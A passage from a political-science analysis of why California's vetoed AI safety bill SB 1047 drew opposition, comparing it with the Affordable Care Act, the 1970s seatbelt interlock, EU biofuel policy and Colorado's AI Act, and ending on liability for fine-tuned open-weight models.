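# How California's SB 1047 Created Its Own Opponents: Self-Undermining Policy and AI Safety Law

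## The bill, its timeline and the idea of self-undermining policy

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. By then its opponents included open-source developers, startup investors, university researchers, AI companies and several Democratic members of Congress.

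Wiener thought he had written a modest bill. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release his office issued on the day of the Assembly vote, he called it a "light touch" measure that wrote into law commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. Particular provisions may have frightened people who might otherwise have stayed neutral or accepted a different text, or the same people might have fought any binding rule on AI. Someone drafting the next law would want to know which explanation holds for which group, because they can rewrite a provision but can do very little about opposition to regulation as such.

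### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the wording both houses approved at the end of August, placed duties mainly on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model was also covered if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could reset the computation thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds were set in the statute and changed only with inflation, so extending the bill to cheaply trained models would have required a new act of the legislature.

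Some duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning exact copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and certain modified copies. This part of the definition mattered most to people who build on models trained by others.

The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable gravity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information the model provided did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere.

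Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as state-backed hackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would apply and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to put named senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, review it every year, and publish a copy with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages blacked out. The state Attorney General could ask for the full version.

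Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and much of the later argument was about how demanding it would be in a field with few settled practices. The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met the standard: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive, so a company could follow its own protocol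 and still lose in court, or win despite a flawed one. Defenders of the bill could fairly call this flexibility, but a lawyer would probably have warned clients about the uncertainty.

Full shutdown, which critics called a "kill switch", was the ability to promptly stop the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. If a company published a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), the duty did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded, because the company did not control them. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

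From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request, to the Attorney General.

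The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who told the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking these rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection applied even to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill, and to cases in which the company had broken no law. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reported a problem.

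The Attorney General could sue for violations. If a violation on or after 1 January 2026 caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

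The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved the state's regulations. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if a later budget act paid for it. The bill's one material benefit to outside groups was therefore in doubt, while its duties on developers needed no budget act.

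### From introduction to veto

Wiener outlined his intentions in an earlier bill, SB 294, in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *Scott Wiener*, lists nine versions of SB 1047 up to 3 July, and the most contested round of amendments followed in mid-August.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | – |
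| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| mid-August | Major amendments | – |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, on the amended text | 30–9 |
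| 29 September | Veto | – |

(Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49–15 on the day; the final tally was 48–16.)

The July text would have made companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments dropped both and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. But the final text was stricter on audits, requiring them annually from 2026 instead of 2028.

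SB 1047 received two no votes in total across its six recorded votes up to 2 July, then twenty-five across the two floor votes at the end of August. The increase is partly because a full chamber has more members than a committee. But the Senate voted on the bill twice as a full chamber, and its no votes rose from one to nine in about three months, even though Wiener had softened the text in several places in between. The campaign against the bill may have gained strength as more people heard about it, or some senators may not have looked closely at the bill in May. The vote counts don't show which explanation is right, or which provisions the nine senators objected to.

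Newsom said the bill singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The legislature had until 30 November to override him and did not. *SB 1047* (2024), an entry in the news organisation CalMatters' database of California bills, still lists the veto as pending consideration in the Senate, under the heading "Failed".

### How a policy can work against itself

Policy feedback is political scientists' term for the ways an existing policy changes the politics that decide its future. The standard American example is Social Security, the federal pension programme created in 1935, which gave retired people a steady income and a reason to defend it. AARP, the large organisation for older Americans, grew alongside the programme and later took part in the politics of reforming it. Feedback that builds support for a policy is self-reinforcing. The policy's defenders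 are constituencies, meaning groups with a stake in a policy and the means to defend or attack it.

Researchers long found mostly self-reinforcing policies because they mostly studied policies that had lasted. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that this emphasis was misplaced, that negative feedback is probably very common, and that the effect of any feedback depends on the surrounding politics. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, later made the similar point that self-reinforcement is one of many possible outcomes and that some policies never take hold. Feedback is self-undermining when the policy itself builds pressure to cut, replace or end it. European support for biofuels is a fairly clear example. Farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups all backed it at first. As its effects on land use and food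 prices became clearer, part of the coalition turned against it, and the European Union reduced the support without abolishing it.

In a 2015 article Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways in which this can happen in a democracy.

A policy can undermine itself by imposing losses that organised interests did not foresee. A group may accept or ignore a law because the losses lie years ahead, result from a late compromise, or appear only when the law interacts with other rules. When the losses arrive, the group has a reason to fight the law and already has the staff, money and contacts to do so. Resistance tends to be even stronger if the losses appear soon after enactment, because the group has not yet spent much on adapting.

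A policy can also undermine itself through politicians and voters. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so a politician can damage a rival by talking about what a policy takes away, even if it gives back more. For this to work, voters have to notice the loss and be able to trace it to the policy and to someone they can blame.

The remaining mechanism is growth in the number of alternatives to a law. A law that has been in place for years usually narrows discussion to small repairs, but one that leaves a group worse off gives that group a reason to spend money developing something different. More alternatives emerge when there are more independent experts. Discontent often changes nothing without a workable alternative, so this mechanism depends on someone drafting one.

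The menu of alternatives to SB 1047 did grow in 2024. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposed the bill, wanted lawmakers to target specific abuses such as deepfake pornography and to require watermarks on AI-generated material. The voter mechanism fits less well, because the opposition came mostly from organised and professional groups. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, claimed that "the vast majority of Californians" backed it. If loss aversion played a part, it was more likely among founders, investors and researchers, who had something specific to lose, than among voters, with elected officials listening to those groups.

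The mechanism of unanticipated losses raises the most serious problem.

### Can a vetoed bill have feedback?

Feedback theory describes policies that already exist, but SB 1047 never took effect. No company wrote a protocol, was audited or was sued by the Attorney General under it. Every cost its opponents complained about was an anticipated loss, meaning a cost that a group expects from a rule not yet in force, whether or not the rule would impose it. Jacobs and Weaver had in mind nearly the opposite case, in which groups fail to anticipate a loss and then feel it. One could reasonably argue that the opposition in California was ordinary lobbying against a proposal, and that calling it feedback doesn't help explain it.

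There are two answers, and neither is free of cost.

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, defines policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to a change, or an attempted change, in policy. SB 1047 fits this definition because it was an attempt to change the status quo and the resistance to it was widely noticed. But the definition requires only that resistance happened, and a bill can meet strong resistance for reasons that have little to do with how its author wrote it. Patashnik makes a stronger claim in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, that policies sometimes generate backlash from within. Applying that claim to SB 1047 requires further evidence.

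The other answer treats the bill as the first step in a sequence. Studies of feedback usually compare a policy with a later one and ask how the first shaped the second. Here SB 1047 is the earlier policy, and the later ones are the AI bills that California and other governments took up afterwards. A failed bill hands out no money and imposes no costs, so it lacks the channel that made Social Security so durable. But people who met while fighting it may stay organised, legislators learn which clauses cause trouble, and a rival proposal drafted as an alternative may become the next bill. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 1047 as background to subsequent work on frontier models. This is only weak evidence that lawmakers kept the bill in view, because committee staff routinely list earlier bills on the same subject.

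The sequence can also be shorter than that. SB 1047 went through at least ten versions, and opponents responded to each. These revisions are about as close as this case comes to a test of whether a provision caused opposition. If a group attacked a provision in June and dropped its opposition after Wiener removed it in August, that is evidence that the provision was the cause. If the group moved on to a different complaint instead, something else was probably behind its opposition.

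In their 2022 review of the feedback literature, Daniel Béland, Andrea Campbell and Kent Weaver warn that a policy's effects are very hard to separate from those of the political forces that produced it. This warning applies to everything built on the second answer. Suppose that a powerful trucking industry in country X wins a fuel tax reserved for roads, while a weak one in country Y wins nothing. Years later, X spends far more on highways than Y. The reserved tax may have caused the difference by guaranteeing the money, or the trucking industry may simply have remained powerful enough to get the roads without the tax.

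If later AI laws turn out to be less strict than SB 1047, the reason may be that legislators learned caution from the fight over the bill and the industry came out of it with a practised lobby. Or large technology companies and investors may have been strong in Sacramento before 2024 and stayed strong, so that a strict law never had much chance. In the second case, SB 1047 created no opponents and only gave existing ones an occasion to act.

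Some early evidence supports the second story. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis dated 29 March 2024, already lists Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition of industry associations as opponents. That was seven weeks after the bill was introduced, before any committee had voted on it and long before it became national news. The industry was not uniformly hostile, since the same analysis lists a "host" of technology companies among the supporters. The associations may have read the first version and disliked what was in it, so their early opposition does not prove that they would have fought any bill. But it does make it less plausible that the later amendments or the summer's publicity turned them into opponents.

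What would separate the two stories, at least in part, is a comparison of groups. A group that had no position on AI regulation before 2024, named a particular clause and changed its mind when the clause changed is good evidence that design matters. A trade association that had opposed technology regulation for years and opposed every version of the bill is evidence of very little beyond its own consistency. Most groups will fall somewhere between, and for some the record is too thin to place them. To keep the comparison fair, the same four questions go to each opposing group:

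1. Which provision did the group object to? A complaint about a named clause can be checked against the text, while a general complaint that the bill would harm innovation fits almost any regulation.
2. Was the expected loss real? Some groups feared duties that the final text did not impose on them. A mistaken fear can still produce real opposition, but the remedy for it is clearer drafting or better explanation, and a weaker law may not help.
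3. Did amendment change the group's position? Wiener rewrote the bill repeatedly, so for several groups there is a before and an after.
4. Was the group already organised and opposed to regulation before February 2024? If it was, SB 1047 may have given it a target without making it an opponent.

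## Four enacted laws that provoked opposition

Enacted laws are easier to study than a vetoed bill because researchers can see which losses occurred, who bore them and what lawmakers did afterwards. The four laws here cover different subjects. The Affordable Care Act reorganised American health insurance, a 1970s federal rule kept cars from starting until people fastened their seatbelts, the European Union promoted fuel made from crops, and Colorado regulated AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Colorado's law most resembles SB 1047 because most of the fight over it also concerned duties that had not yet taken effect.

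### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act, which President Barack Obama signed in 2010, extended health insurance by subsidising private insurance for people on low and middle incomes, widening Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and barring insurers from refusing people who were already ill. To keep healthy people in the market, it also required most individuals to hold insurance or pay a penalty, a requirement that became known as the individual mandate.

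Many supporters of the Affordable Care Act expected the conflict over it to fade once millions of people had something to lose from repeal, as had happened with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare was controversial before Congress passed it in 1965, but five years later hardly any politician would have proposed abolishing it. In *Unraveling from Within*, Oberlander and Weaver (2015) tried to explain why opposition to the Affordable Care Act had not faded in the same way by its fifth anniversary. The number of uninsured Americans fell by about 9 to 12 million in the first year of the law's main provisions, yet in March 2015 more people still opposed the law (47 percent) than favoured it (40 percent).

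Part of their explanation is timing. Congress tried to put the Affordable Care Act's benefits first and its costs later. From 2010 parents could keep children on their insurance until age 26, while the "Cadillac tax" on expensive employer plans was not due to start until 2018. But the largest benefits, the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion, did not start until 2013–14, at about the same time as most of the law's taxes and penalties. Until then, the people who stood to gain most had few benefits to defend.

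Oberlander and Weaver use the Affordable Care Act's individual mandate to show that campaigners with enough resources can build strong opposition to a provision before it takes effect. The Congressional Budget Office expected only about 4 million people to pay the penalty in 2016, because exemptions covered some 24 million of the 30 million who would still be uninsured. Even so, the mandate was consistently unpopular and made the whole reform look punitive. Much of the resentment came from people who would never have paid anything, which makes this the part of the law's history that most resembles the fight in California.

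The way the law distributed its gains and losses also hurt it. A tax on medical device makers would have raised only about $29 billion over ten years, a small part of the law's funding, but it fell on one industry that could see exactly what it was paying. The industry lobbied for repeal and won support in both parties. In autumn 2013 insurers cancelled policies held by some of the roughly 5 percent of Americans who bought insurance individually. Obama had promised that people who liked their plan could keep it, so he had to let states allow the old policies to continue. The benefits reached different groups at different times under different rules, and many uninsured people did not understand what the law offered them.

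Oberlander and Weaver think bad drafting caused some of the opposition. Looser rules for existing insurance plans, for example, would have softened the anger over cancellations. But they doubt that better drafting would have changed the outcome much. Democrats needed sixty votes in the Senate and had to find about $1 trillion in taxes and savings, so they could do little to make benefits more generous or start them earlier. If they had foreseen the consequences, some would probably have voted no and the law would have failed. A law may need features that later provoke opposition in order to pass.

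Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer warned in 2013, before the main provisions took effect, that the law might not build the support its authors counted on. They argued that policy feedback has limits, because a law can fail to create defenders if its design is weak, the institutions around it work against it, or it arrives at a bad time. A law can have this problem without creating enemies, and vice versa.

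Average opinion of the Affordable Care Act barely moved in the law's first five years, but William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins found in *Offsetting Policy Feedback Effects* (2021) that its components moved different groups in opposite directions. The Medicaid expansion tended to make low-income people more favourable to the law, while people who depended on the new insurance marketplaces tended to turn against it where premiums rose sharply.

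The law also survived, despite the prediction that it would unravel. *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019) examines the attempt to repeal it in 2017, when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. By then parts of the law had supporters among insurers, state governors and state Medicaid directors, and public approval rose while Congress debated repeal. Republicans found it hard to remove the unpopular provisions without damaging popular ones. Congress kept the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion but did eventually undo several provisions that imposed visible losses. It cut the mandate penalty to zero in 2017 and repealed the device tax and the Cadillac tax in 2019.

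### The seatbelt interlock

The seatbelt interlock rule lasted a much shorter time. In 1972 the US Department of Transportation gave carmakers two options for cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. They could install devices that protected front-seat occupants automatically, such as air bags, or an interlock that kept the engine from starting until those occupants had fastened their seatbelts. Most manufacturers chose the interlock.

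Most American drivers did not wear seatbelts at the time, so the device interfered with their habit at the start of every trip. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also be heavy enough for the sensor to register an unbelted passenger, and the car would not start. Drivers understood this loss without a campaign to explain it, and they knew that the federal government was responsible.

Congress ended the interlock mandate in October 1974, about fourteen months after it began. It also left the regulator with less authority than it had when it wrote the rule. Congress prohibited any future standard that relied on an interlock or a continuous warning buzzer, and gave itself the power to veto new standards that manufacturers could meet with something other than belts. The US Supreme Court later recounted the episode in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a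 case about a later rule on automatic protection.

Almost nobody had a reason to defend the interlock. Its benefit was fewer deaths and injuries across the population, and the people it would have saved could not know who they were. Carmakers had picked it as the alternative to air bags, so customers' anger was reason enough to drop it. Members of Congress had never voted for the device, which an agency had imposed, so they probably lost very little by abolishing it.

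The rule's reach was clear, so uncertainty played no part in the reaction. The reaction also did not require a well-funded lobby. The losses were spread across many people but concentrated in time, in one irritating moment at the start of each trip.

### Biofuels in the European Union

Unlike the two American cases, the European case involved supporters who changed their minds. In 2003 the European Union set a target for biofuels to make up 5.75 percent of transport fuel by 2010. These fuels were made mainly from crops such as rapeseed, wheat and sugar beet. In 2009 it adopted a binding target of 10 percent renewable energy in transport by 2020, which member states expected to meet largely with biofuels.

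In a 2017 study of the policy, the political scientist Grace Skogstad found both self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback. The self-undermining feedback came from effects that few people had considered in 2003. When farmers use land for fuel crops, others may clear forest or grassland elsewhere to grow the missing food, and the carbon this releases can cancel much of the fuel's benefit. Researchers call this indirect land-use change. World food prices also rose steeply in 2007 and 2008, and critics blamed biofuels for part of the increase. Environmental and development groups then attacked a policy that part of the same movement had helped to promote.

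They won only part of what they wanted. In 2012 the European Commission proposed to limit crop-based biofuels to 5 percent of transport energy, and in 2015 the member states and the European Parliament settled on 7 percent. Farmers and producers had invested because of the earlier targets and fought to protect that investment. The policy had therefore created defenders as well as critics, and both were strong enough to shape the compromise.

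The coalition's members supported biofuels for unrelated reasons. Farmers and producers wanted to sell the crops and the fuel, whatever the climate effects were. Environmental groups expected biofuels to cut emissions, so new evidence could remove their reason for support. A careful reading of the 2003 text would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in how world agriculture responded. Better drafting can help fix a vague definition, but it is much less useful when the relevant facts are not yet known.

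### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad U.S. state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as employment, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment based on race, sex or another protected characteristic in decisions that an AI system helps make.

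The duties fell on "developers", which built or substantially modified the systems, and "deployers", which used them to make decisions. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to document their systems' uses, training data and risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when AI was part of a decision and let them challenge the result. A deployer could be a bank, a hospital or an ordinary employer that had bought software to sort job applications, though small deployers were exempt from some duties. The law therefore gave far more organisations a reason to worry than SB 1047, which addressed a handful of companies that trained the largest models.

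Industry objected mainly to the law's breadth. The Colorado Sun (2024) described a letter to Governor Jared Polis from the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies. The association thought the definition of AI could cover all software. It also objected to the right of appeal, because consumers could not tell whether discrimination had caused an unwelcome decision, so companies would have to handle appeals against any such decision. It called the requirements "vague and very broad" and said nobody seemed to understand how they would work in practice.

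The law's likely supporters were lukewarm. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called its enforcement provisions very weak and its small-business exemption far too broad, though he thought the law was as good as he could have hoped for. One large company, Workday, which sells human resources software, congratulated Polis on what it called a critical first step.

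Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but wrote to the legislature about his reservations. He had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, leaving time to improve it. According to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, almost immediately signed a letter promising to revisit the law. The late start was a concession that helped the bill become law, but it also gave opponents a deadline to work towards, and the letter gave them a written promise of change from the officials responsible for the act. In the meantime no consumer received a notice or won an appeal, so nobody could point to anyone the law had helped.

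#### Why the start date moved

A task force spent about a year looking for a compromise, but the 2025 regular session ended without one. Polis then put the act on the agenda of an August 2025 special session, which he had called mainly to repair the state budget. The state's budget director expected the act to add $2.5 million to $5 million a year to the state's own costs, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counted four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

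On the Sunday night of that session, the negotiators thought they had a deal. It would have simplified the disclosure duties further, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the deal had fallen apart by Monday morning, mainly over how much liability each would carry if a system discriminated. Rodriguez told the Senate that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together but that "big tech" disliked the liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* (2025) that the proposed deal "fell short" and that the state now had a chance to write clearer rules. Rodriguez cut his bill down to a single change, a new start date of 30 June 2026, and both houses passed it. Representative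 Brianna Titone, his co-sponsor, took her name off it in protest.

Rodriguez said the compromise collapsed because technology companies preferred the unamended 2024 law. If so, paperwork cannot have been their main grievance, because the compromise would have reduced it. Either the compromise's liability terms worried them more than anything in the original act, or they expected a better deal in 2026. Business Law Today argued that the delay was no victory for large technology companies because the act still stood, but the act was gone nine months later.

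#### What the legislature did in 2026

A working group with members from technology, business, labour and the law published a proposal on 17 March 2026. Its members said it needed more work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 to replace the 2024 act on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6 within nine days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 act had passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis signed the new act on 14 May, six and a half weeks before the old one was due to take effect.

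The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to report discovered discrimination to the Attorney General. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, described these as important safety and testing requirements. Companies must still tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about them. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain in plain language what part the system played, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The Attorney General must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, if it can be fixed, before going to court.

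The legislature also settled how to divide liability between developers and deployers, the question that had caused the 2025 deal to fail. Courts will divide responsibility for unlawful discrimination according to relative fault, and a developer is not liable if the deployer used the product in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or contracted for, according to a summary by the legislature's staff (Vivek 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*).

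The new law is only partly weaker. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law removed exemptions for banks and credit unions and probably lowered the threshold for coverage, since a system now counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision. Rodriguez sounded resigned. "Everybody lost and everybody won," he told The Colorado Sun (2026), adding that the law had less consumer protection than he would have liked. He described the 2024 act as "pretty aggressive" to CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

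Opposition had almost disappeared in the legislature but continued outside it. The Attorney General had to write detailed rules, and on 26 October 2026 Crenshaw (2026) objected to the draft for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He welcomed several revisions but complained that parts of the draft went beyond the statute, and he asked that no duty begin until twelve months after the final rules were published. The complaint about unclear reach was now about the rules rather than the statute. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued the state over the original act. With the agreement of both sides, a federal court has temporarily barred the Attorney General from starting enforcement, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). In mid-November the new duties were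 still due to begin on 1 January 2027, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado’s Updated AI Law* (2026) confirms.

### Which design features look risky

To prevent backlash, Patashnik advises reformers to work out who is likely to organise against a policy while they can still change it. They should then design the policy to weaken those people's reasons for opposing it, for example by compensating the losers or by building up a group that wants the policy to last. Oberlander and Weaver list conditions that make self-undermining feedback worse, including losses that arrive early, beneficiaries who are unorganised and gain only a little each, and provisions open to legal challenge.

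Together with the four laws, this suggests a short list of risky features, each with a clear example and a case that fits badly.

| Risky feature | Clearest example | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible losses, concentrated on one group or at one moment | Seatbelt interlock; cancelled insurance policies in 2013 | Most US states later required drivers to wear seatbelts, and those laws lasted |
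| Uncertain reach | Colorado's 2024 definition of AI | Colorado's 2026 act covers some organisations that the 2024 act exempted, and it passed almost unanimously |
| Late or diffuse benefits | Colorado's 2024 act; the health insurance subsidies that began in 2014 | EU biofuels policy gave farmers and producers early, concentrated gains and still lost supporters |
| No group with a stake in defence | Seatbelt interlock | The Affordable Care Act gained its strongest defenders only after several years |

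Some of these features matter more in combination. A policy can survive a large visible loss if a group with an equally visible gain will fight for it, as European farmers did. Uncertain reach makes losses look bigger, because everyone who might be covered counts the full loss as their own. The Colorado Technology Association's complaint that a definition took in all software had this effect, turning a law about hiring and lending tools into something any software company could fear. A long delay before a law takes effect harms it mainly when the benefits are delayed too, because the expected losses can do political damage immediately.

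Later seatbelt laws help test the first feature. Beginning with New York in 1984, nearly every state required drivers to wear a belt. These laws had the same purpose as the interlock and caused the same inconvenience, but a driver who ignored them could still start the car and would only occasionally pay a fine. This suggests that the interlock failed more because of how it enforced belt use than because it required it. But attitudes to seatbelts had also changed in the intervening ten years, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

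### How much four cases can show

These four laws were selected because they met resistance. A fair test would also need laws with the same features that met no resistance and laws without them that did. Many statutes have vague definitions and distant start dates but never attract lobbying. If most statutes have these features, vagueness and delay explain little about why a few provoke opposition.

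The list also has as many features as laws, and most of the laws have more than one feature. Colorado's 2024 act combined concentrated duties, uncertain reach, late and diffuse benefits and half-hearted defenders, so we cannot tell from its fate which of these mattered most. It is also easy for someone who already knows that a law failed to call its losses "visible" or its defenders "weak". Nobody judged these features before the outcomes were known, and judgements made then would be much stronger evidence.

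The other rival explanation is that politics, rather than the wording of the laws, caused the opposition. Oberlander and Weaver attribute much of the Affordable Care Act's troubles to party polarisation. Republicans had strong reasons to emphasise every loss however the law was drafted, and it might have been almost as unpopular with a smooth launch and no cancelled policies. Polarisation can hardly explain the opposition to the interlock, which Congress abolished when the parties were much closer together.

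Comparisons inside a single law are stronger evidence because they hold much of the politics constant. The device tax and the Medicaid expansion were part of the same statute and faced the same hostile party. Congress repealed the tax, which hurt a concentrated group and had almost no supporters, but did not repeal the expansion. In surveys, Hobbs and Hopkins also found opposite reactions to different components of one law.

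In Colorado, the votes against fell in two years from 22 to 6 in the House and from 7 to 1 in the Senate, after a rewrite that removed several of the duties businesses had attacked. Other circumstances had also changed. A December 2025 executive order from President Donald Trump had criticised Colorado's act by name, xAI had gone to court, and legislators faced a 30 June start date that many of them did not want. Some who voted yes may have liked the new design, and others may have been voting to get rid of the old law.

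## Open-source developers and responsibility for modified models

Developers who share open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, had a more specific complaint against SB 1047 than most other opponents. Most people in the 2024 debate called these models "open source".

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, refuse some requests, close accounts and switch the model off. A company that publishes the weights loses these controls over the copies other people download, and it cannot recall those copies or stop anyone from training them further. SB 1047 gave both kinds of company the same duties, several of which were much easier to meet for a company that had kept control.

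Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In its analysis of 18 June 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). The committee thought the specifications were roughly right but possibly unreliable. OpenAI had also told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is about 65 million times fewer than the reported total for GPT-4. Someone with a modest budget could therefore alter a model that had cost $100 million to train, and its developer would have no say.

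### Modified copies in the successive texts

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September, and the rules on modified copies changed several times.

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "derivative model" as any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. The definition set no limit on the amount of modification. A model would have remained a derivative even if a firm had spent more on retraining it than its creator had spent on building it.

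Most duties fell on the developer of the original model. Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April, that developer had to adopt reasonable safeguards before release to prevent anyone from using "the model, or a derivative model, to cause a critical harm". It also had to set reasonable requirements for people who built derivatives, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A developer could avoid most of these duties by certifying that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. But the certification had to account for later modification, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out those capabilities, so a company planning to publish weights still had to consider how others might modify its model.

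The California Legislature's 5 June text of the bill first limited the original developer's responsibility for modified models. A model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computation used to train the original. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold for a covered model. The original developer remained responsible for the safety of versions modified with less computation than that.

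The committee had doubts about its own rule. Its staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much additional training. Their remedy let a new regulator reset the figure from 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. This was a reasonable answer to scientific uncertainty, but in the meantime it left original developers with a responsibility that the committee thought they might be unable to meet.

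The same amendments closed a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties, and because an exact copy was a derivative, a company could have claimed the exemption by moving its own model to other machines. The committee therefore extended the duties to both covered models and their derivatives. It also abolished the certificate that exempted developers from most duties, partly because the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that nobody could certify a model before training it. Both changes made sense for companies that kept their models private, but for companies that published weights, they extended most of the main safety duties to other people's modifications and removed a way to avoid those duties.

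In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the bill as requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as original models. The final text still covered derivatives but softened the standard to reasonable care, and it added a $10 million cost condition to the rules on fine-tuning.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

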